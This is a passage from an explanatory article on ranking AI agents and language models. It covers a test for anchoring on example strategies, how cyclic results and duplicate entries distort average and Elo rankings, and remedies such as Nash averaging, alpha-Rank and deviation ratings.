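But the fall from 55% to 45% doesn't prove that the example made strategies worse. Perhaps only the more careful attempts produced working programs without an example, and the example helped weaker attempts do so too. The comparison would be fairer if every attempt had enough chances to fix its errors. LLM Skirmish let models fix failed scripts but published no failure rates.

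### A test for anchoring

A designer can measure the effect by running the same model many times on the same game and changing only the examples:

| condition | what the model receives | purpose |
|---|---|---|
| no example | rules and programming instructions | shows what the model does anyway |
| one example | one competent strategy as well | shows the total effect of an example |
| contrasting examples | a rush, an economic strategy and a defensive one | tests whether variety weakens the pull |
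| poor example | a program that runs but plays badly | detects copying that good results can't explain |

In the single-example condition, the designer should give each run one of the three competent strategies, chosen at random. Otherwise the test would measure the effect of one particular strategy. The designer should also vary the order of the contrasting examples. It would also help to add a skeleton like StarSkirmish's, which shows the format but contains almost no strategy.

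Each condition needs a measure of validity, which is the share of programs that run correctly on the first attempt, and a win rate. The win rate should come from games against a fixed set of opponents, some of them held out, and not from games between the conditions.

Distance from the example is harder to measure. It should reflect how the programs play, not how their code looks, so the designer can play the submission and the example against the same n opponents. If their win rates against opponent i are s_i and e_i, the distance is

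D = (|s_1 − e_1| + … + |s_n − e_n|) / n

The designer then takes the average distance from the example for programs written by agents that didn't see it, and subtracts the average for programs written by agents that did. If those averages are 30 and 12 percentage points, seeing the example moved the programs 18 points closer to it.

As with the Core War warriors, programs with similar win rates can play differently, so the designer should also compare decisions, such as when a program first attacks and how much it spends on workers. Suppose a rush appears in 20% of runs without an example and 70% of runs with one. With 40 runs in each condition, the 50-point difference has a standard error of about 10 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. A 15-point difference would be inconclusive.

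The poor example should be chosen carefully, because if it loses through one obvious mistake, a model may fix that mistake and keep the rest. This still counts as anchoring if the remaining plan is unusual among programs written without an example. A model that does the opposite of the poor example has also been influenced by it, but this would raise the average distance instead of lowering it.

The number of runs needed depends on how much a model's programs vary in score. In version 0.2 of StarSkirmish, the best and worst of Astra's five bots were 9 points apart, and those of Google's Gemini 4 Argon were 18 points apart. If the scores follow a bell curve, these ranges suggest standard deviations of about 4 and 8 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change in win rate, a designer would need about 10 runs per condition for Astra and nearly 40 for Argon.

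If the skeleton prevents as many failures as a full example and doesn't change which strategies agents choose, the designer should supply the skeleton. If only full examples get enough programs working, several contrasting examples are safer than one, provided the test shows that they narrow agents' strategies less. In either case, the designer should enter the unedited examples in the contest and publish their scores, so readers can see how much of an agent's result it could have got by copying.

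## Ranking agents when results run in circles

The same match results can produce different rankings under different scoring rules. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors tournament has four entries: rock, paper, scissors and a copy of rock. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1:

| | against rock | against copy of rock | against paper | against scissors | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rock | – | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
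| copy of rock | 0 | – | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| paper | 1 | 1 | – | −1 | 1/3 |
| scissors | −1 | −1 | 1 | – | −1/3 |

Paper comes first only because two of the four entries play rock. Suppose the organisers keep these four as reference opponents and score each new agent by its average result against them. Paper then earns 1/4 of a point, rock 0 and scissors −1/4, whatever anyone else enters. This scoring makes paper a dominant strategy, although rock-paper-scissors itself has none.

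Scoring by average points can also keep a strategy that beats every other from ranking first. Perez Nieves and colleagues discuss a fourth throw in rock-paper-scissors that earns 2/5 of a point against each of the others. In a field of five rocks, one paper, one scissors and one fourth throw, paper ranks first with an average of 0.51 points, and the fourth throw averages 0.40. If the organisers counted wins instead of points, the fourth throw would be dominant.

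Elo ratings shift in the same way. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time, so all three have a rating of 0. Adding a copy of C lowers A to −63 and raises B to 63.

Adding copies of tasks can similarly distort a ranking. Balduzzi and colleagues also describe three agents that average 86, 85 and 84 on three tasks. Adding a minor variant of the third task, at which the third agent is best, changes the averages to 84, 85 and 88 and reverses the order.

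### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues' remedy, Nash averaging, treats the table of results as a two-player game. Each player secretly picks an agent, either directly or at random with probabilities of their choosing, and earns that agent's result against the other player's agent. An agent's score is its average result against the mix of agents that the players use at equilibrium.

With the extra rock, the equilibrium mix is one-third paper, one-third scissors and one-third rock. The two rocks can split their third in any way, so the method chooses the most even split and gives each of them one-sixth. The scores are then:

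- each rock: −1/3 against paper + 1/3 against scissors = 0
- paper: 1/6 + 1/6 against the rocks − 1/3 against scissors = 0
- scissors: −1/6 − 1/6 against the rocks + 1/3 against paper = 0

All four agents tie, and a hundred copies of rock would only share the same one-third weight. In the game with the fourth throw, the equilibrium puts all its weight on that throw, which scores 0 while the others score −2/5. So Nash averaging also finds the strategy that the simple average did not reveal.

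For real matches, the method replaces each win rate p with its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). This is 0 for a 50% win rate, 2.2 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%.

The method also works for tests without opponents. One player picks an agent, and the other tries to pick a task that the agent does badly on. Balduzzi and colleagues applied this to published results for 20 agents on 54 Atari video games. The agents included a human player and a program that pressed buttons at random.

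The human ranked eighth on a simple average, scoring 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best program scored 0.76. Under Nash averaging, the human tied for first with four programs, at 0.35. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that programs had not yet surpassed people on these games, and that the collection had too many games that suited programs.

That conclusion rests mostly on four of the 54 games. Double Dunk, Centipede, Private Eye and Asterix together had 95% of the weight. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* criticises the method for judging agents on a few tasks when much more data is available. It also points out that if a method ignores copies of a task, evaluators can't make an important task count for more.

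### Noisy results and multiple equilibria

A small change in the results can greatly change the scores. Suppose A beats B 82% of the time and B beats C 82% of the time. If C wins 51% of its games against A, the three agents form a cycle and all score 0. If A wins 51% instead, the equilibrium puts all its weight on A, and the scores become 0 for A, −0.04 for C and −1.5 for B.

B falls from a tie for first to a distant last because of games it didn't play. If A and C play each other 100 times, the standard error of the win rate is 5 percentage points, so chance could easily decide B's place. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the equilibrium can jump like this. An evaluator can check for it by resampling the match results many times and reporting how much each score varies.

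Choosing an equilibrium is harder outside two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In those games, all equilibria give the same average result, but other games can have equilibria that lead to different scores. Suppose two drivers each earn 1 point if they drive on the same side of the road and 0 otherwise. Both drivers keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. An agent that always drives on the left scores 1 against the first equilibrium and 0 against the second.

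The same happens in a long repeated prisoner's dilemma, where universal defection and universal Tit for Tat are both equilibria. An evaluator who uses an equilibrium to rank agents on cooperation must first choose which one, and that choice can determine the winner.

### Why cycles are widest at middling skill

How much these problems matter depends on how many cycles a game has, and at what level of skill. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the games people enjoy share the shape of a spinning top. Height represents skill, and the width at each height represents how many strategies beat one another in cycles. The top and bottom are narrow because there are few ways to play very well or to lose to everyone, and the middle is wide because there are many ways to play at an average level.

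To measure the shape, Czarnecki and colleagues sort agents into layers. They find the equilibrium mix of the whole field, put every agent with any weight in it into the top layer, remove those agents, and repeat with the rest. The version of rock-paper-scissors with a well and dynamite makes a miniature spinning top:

| layer | throws | size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | dynamite | 1 |
| 2 | paper, scissors, well | 3 |
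| 3 | rock | 1 |

The researchers did this for eight small board games from *OpenSpiel* (2019), a software library for research on games. The games included noughts and crosses, Connect Four, and Go on three-by-three and four-by-four boards. For each game, they made about 1,000 agents by varying a search program's random choices and how far it looked ahead, including some agents that tried to lose. In all eight games, the layers were largest at middling skill.

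Czarnecki and colleagues found the same shape among about 900 players from AlphaStar's StarCraft II league, but this is weaker evidence about StarCraft itself because later players had trained to beat earlier ones, which had never trained to defend themselves. The bottom of the shape may therefore be a product of the training, as the researchers acknowledge. *JiangJun* (2023) analyses more than 10,000 online games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, between human players and also finds the strongest cycles at middling ratings.

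Colonel Blotto is an exception. Its layers kept growing as skill increased, because a strong player has to be unpredictable about which fields get the most troops. A strong Blotto agent therefore needs more varied opponents than a middling one. MG-Ref, the frozen set from the MindGames competition, has only three opponents for Blotto, so it may rank the strongest agents poorly.

Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that full-sized Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. The proof uses the same trick as Southampton's prisoner's dilemma programs. Each strategy encodes an identity number in its opening moves and reads its opponent's number. Both then look up which of them is supposed to win, and the other gives up. Almost nobody would play like this, but the proof shows that no field of agents could include every cycle.

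### How many opponents a field needs

The field needs to cover the different styles at a given level. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that if a training group contains a whole layer, any agent that beats every member of the group must come from a higher layer. In the miniature game, only dynamite beats all three of paper, scissors and well. But an agent that trains only against scissors might learn rock, which is in a lower layer.

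They tested this with a simulation that began with a group of the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest one with the weakest available agent that beat the group on average. Small groups got stuck in cycles, but groups above a certain size, which depended on the game, nearly always reached the best strategies. One agent was enough in a perfectly transitive game, and no group was large enough in an artificial game made entirely of cycles.

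A test also needs the most varied opponents when it evaluates middling agents, and ten opponents with different styles are more useful than a hundred that play alike. A designer can sort a trial set of opponents into layers and add more opponents until the layers stop growing.

Strong agents can still be exploitable if the top is narrow. The board-game experiments used ordinary search programs, none of them trained to beat a particular opponent. A similar sample of Go programs would probably have missed the exploiter that captured KataGo's rings.

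### Alpha-Rank

*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) models a population in which everyone uses the same agent. Occasionally, one member tries a different agent, which tends to spread if it does better. The method ranks agents by the share of time the population spends using each in the long run. It always gives a single ranking, even in games with more than two players, so there is no need to choose an equilibrium. The paper applies the method to programs for Go, chess, poker and simulated football.

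In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, alpha-Rank's population spends a third of its time on each throw. Adding a copy of a throw changes these shares. If there are two rocks and selection is strong, a population that uses scissors is twice as likely to meet a rock that can replace it, so it spends half as long on scissors as on paper. It spends 40% of its time on paper, 20% on scissors and 20% on each rock. Paper comes first, as it did on the simple average.

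### Ratings that copies cannot shift

Copies are a practical problem for language-model leaderboards because companies release many similar models and users submit many similar prompts. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first rating method for games with any number of players and any payoffs whose ratings stay the same when copies are added.

The method imagines a coordinator who draws a combination of strategies, one for each player, from known probabilities. The probabilities form a "coarse correlated equilibrium" if no player would gain on average by ignoring the coordinator and always using one fixed strategy. The rating of a strategy s is

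r(s) = average of (payoff from always using s − payoff from following the coordinator)

so the highest possible rating is 0. When there are several such equilibria, the method looks for the one in which even the most tempting switch is as unattractive as possible. It fixes the rating of that switch and repeats the process for the remaining strategies.

In the driving game, the coordinator tosses a coin and sends both drivers to the left or both to the right. Following the coordinator always earns 1 point, while always driving on the left earns 1/2 on average, so its rating is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2. Driving on the right gets the same rating, so the method doesn't have to favour one side. A copy of "left" would also get −1/2 and leave the other ratings unchanged. In two-player zero-sum games, the method gives the same ranking as Nash averaging.

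Marris and colleagues applied it to August 2024 results from LiveBench, a set of 18 tasks for language models. They set up a game in which two players each choose a model and a third chooses a task. The model players compare their scores on that task, and the task player earns more when the scores are further apart. This favours tasks that separate good models, whereas the Atari analysis favoured tasks that were simply hard.

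Elo and the simple average gave nearly identical ratings. Deviation ratings put GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro in a tie for first. Each had its own strengths. Claude, for example, was strong at writing code and Gemini at summarising. The tie is less convenient than a single winner, but it shows that the choice depends on the task.

In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) tested a related method against deliberate manipulation. They compared 17 models on 500 prompts, using Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. At first, the new ranking was close to the Elo ranking, with a few models moving one or two places. They then added copies of prompts on which the top model, also Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly. After 250 extra prompts, its Elo rank had fallen sharply, but it stayed first under the new method even after 500. A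 judge may favour its own answers, so the experiment is better evidence of how stable the rankings are than of which model was best.

In a separate simulation, Liu and colleagues modelled developers trying to maximise their ratings. New models concentrated on the skills that prompts tested most often and neglected the others under Elo, whereas their focus moved from skill to skill under the equilibrium ratings. The scoring rule can therefore push developers towards one strategy even when the tasks allow many.

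### Copies with noisy scores

These guarantees apply to exact copies with exact results. In practice, two identical models get slightly different scores by chance, and a company can advertise the higher one. If each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the higher of two copies' ratings will be about 6 points too high on average.

When models score close together, a few points can change a model's rank by many places. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) reports simulations in which entering one extra copy of a model raised some models by about eight places on leaderboards such as the one for coding. The very best and worst models gained little. An alternative ranking mechanism, YRWR, reduced the average gain to about zero, although some models still rose by up to two places.

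Real variants may also be slightly worse than the original instead of identical. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) covers this case with a method that gives each model a share of a lottery. Adding equal or weaker versions of one model leaves every other model's share unchanged.

Even a method that handles copies in theory may need more data when they are present. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) tested several ranking methods that choose which agents to evaluate next. Adding eight copies to a field of eight agents generally increased errors in ranking the original eight. One likely reason is that the copies used up evaluations that could have gone to the originals.

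### The case for a simple average

A simple average is easy to check, and duplicate agents in a test field can carry useful information. Suppose 90% of the opponents an agent will meet once deployed throw rock, 5% throw paper and 5% throw scissors. Paper will earn 0.85 points per round, rock 0 and scissors −0.85. A simple average over a test field with the same proportions would give these scores, while Nash averaging would rate all three equally.

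Equilibrium scores can also give the most weight to a strategy that hardly anyone uses. Suppose KataGo beats human amateurs 99.9% of the time, amateurs beat the ring exploiter 99% of the time, and the exploiter beats KataGo 97% of the time. Nash averaging puts 46% of the weight on the exploiter and gives all three the same score. The equal scores correctly show that each of them can be beaten. But KataGo is still the best of the three to consult about a Go position, and a simple average over ordinary opponents would rank it first.

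Balduzzi and colleagues accept some of this criticism. They write that Nash averaging takes control away from the user, who may have good reasons to prefer different weights, and that its results are only as good as the agents and tasks in the data.

An average score suits an evaluator who knows how often an agent will face each opponent or task and can build the field to match. An equilibrium score is more useful when opponents can choose their strategies after seeing the agent, or when anyone can add entries to the field.

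Changing which agents are compared can have little effect on the overall ranking but still move a particular agent several places. *The One-Word Census* (2026) ranks 105 language models by how conventional their one-word answers are compared with everyone else's. When it compared each model only with unrelated models, the new ranking correlated at 0.993 with the original, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which belongs to the largest family, moved from 25th to 17th. Readers can run the same check on any contest that publishes its full table of pairwise results.
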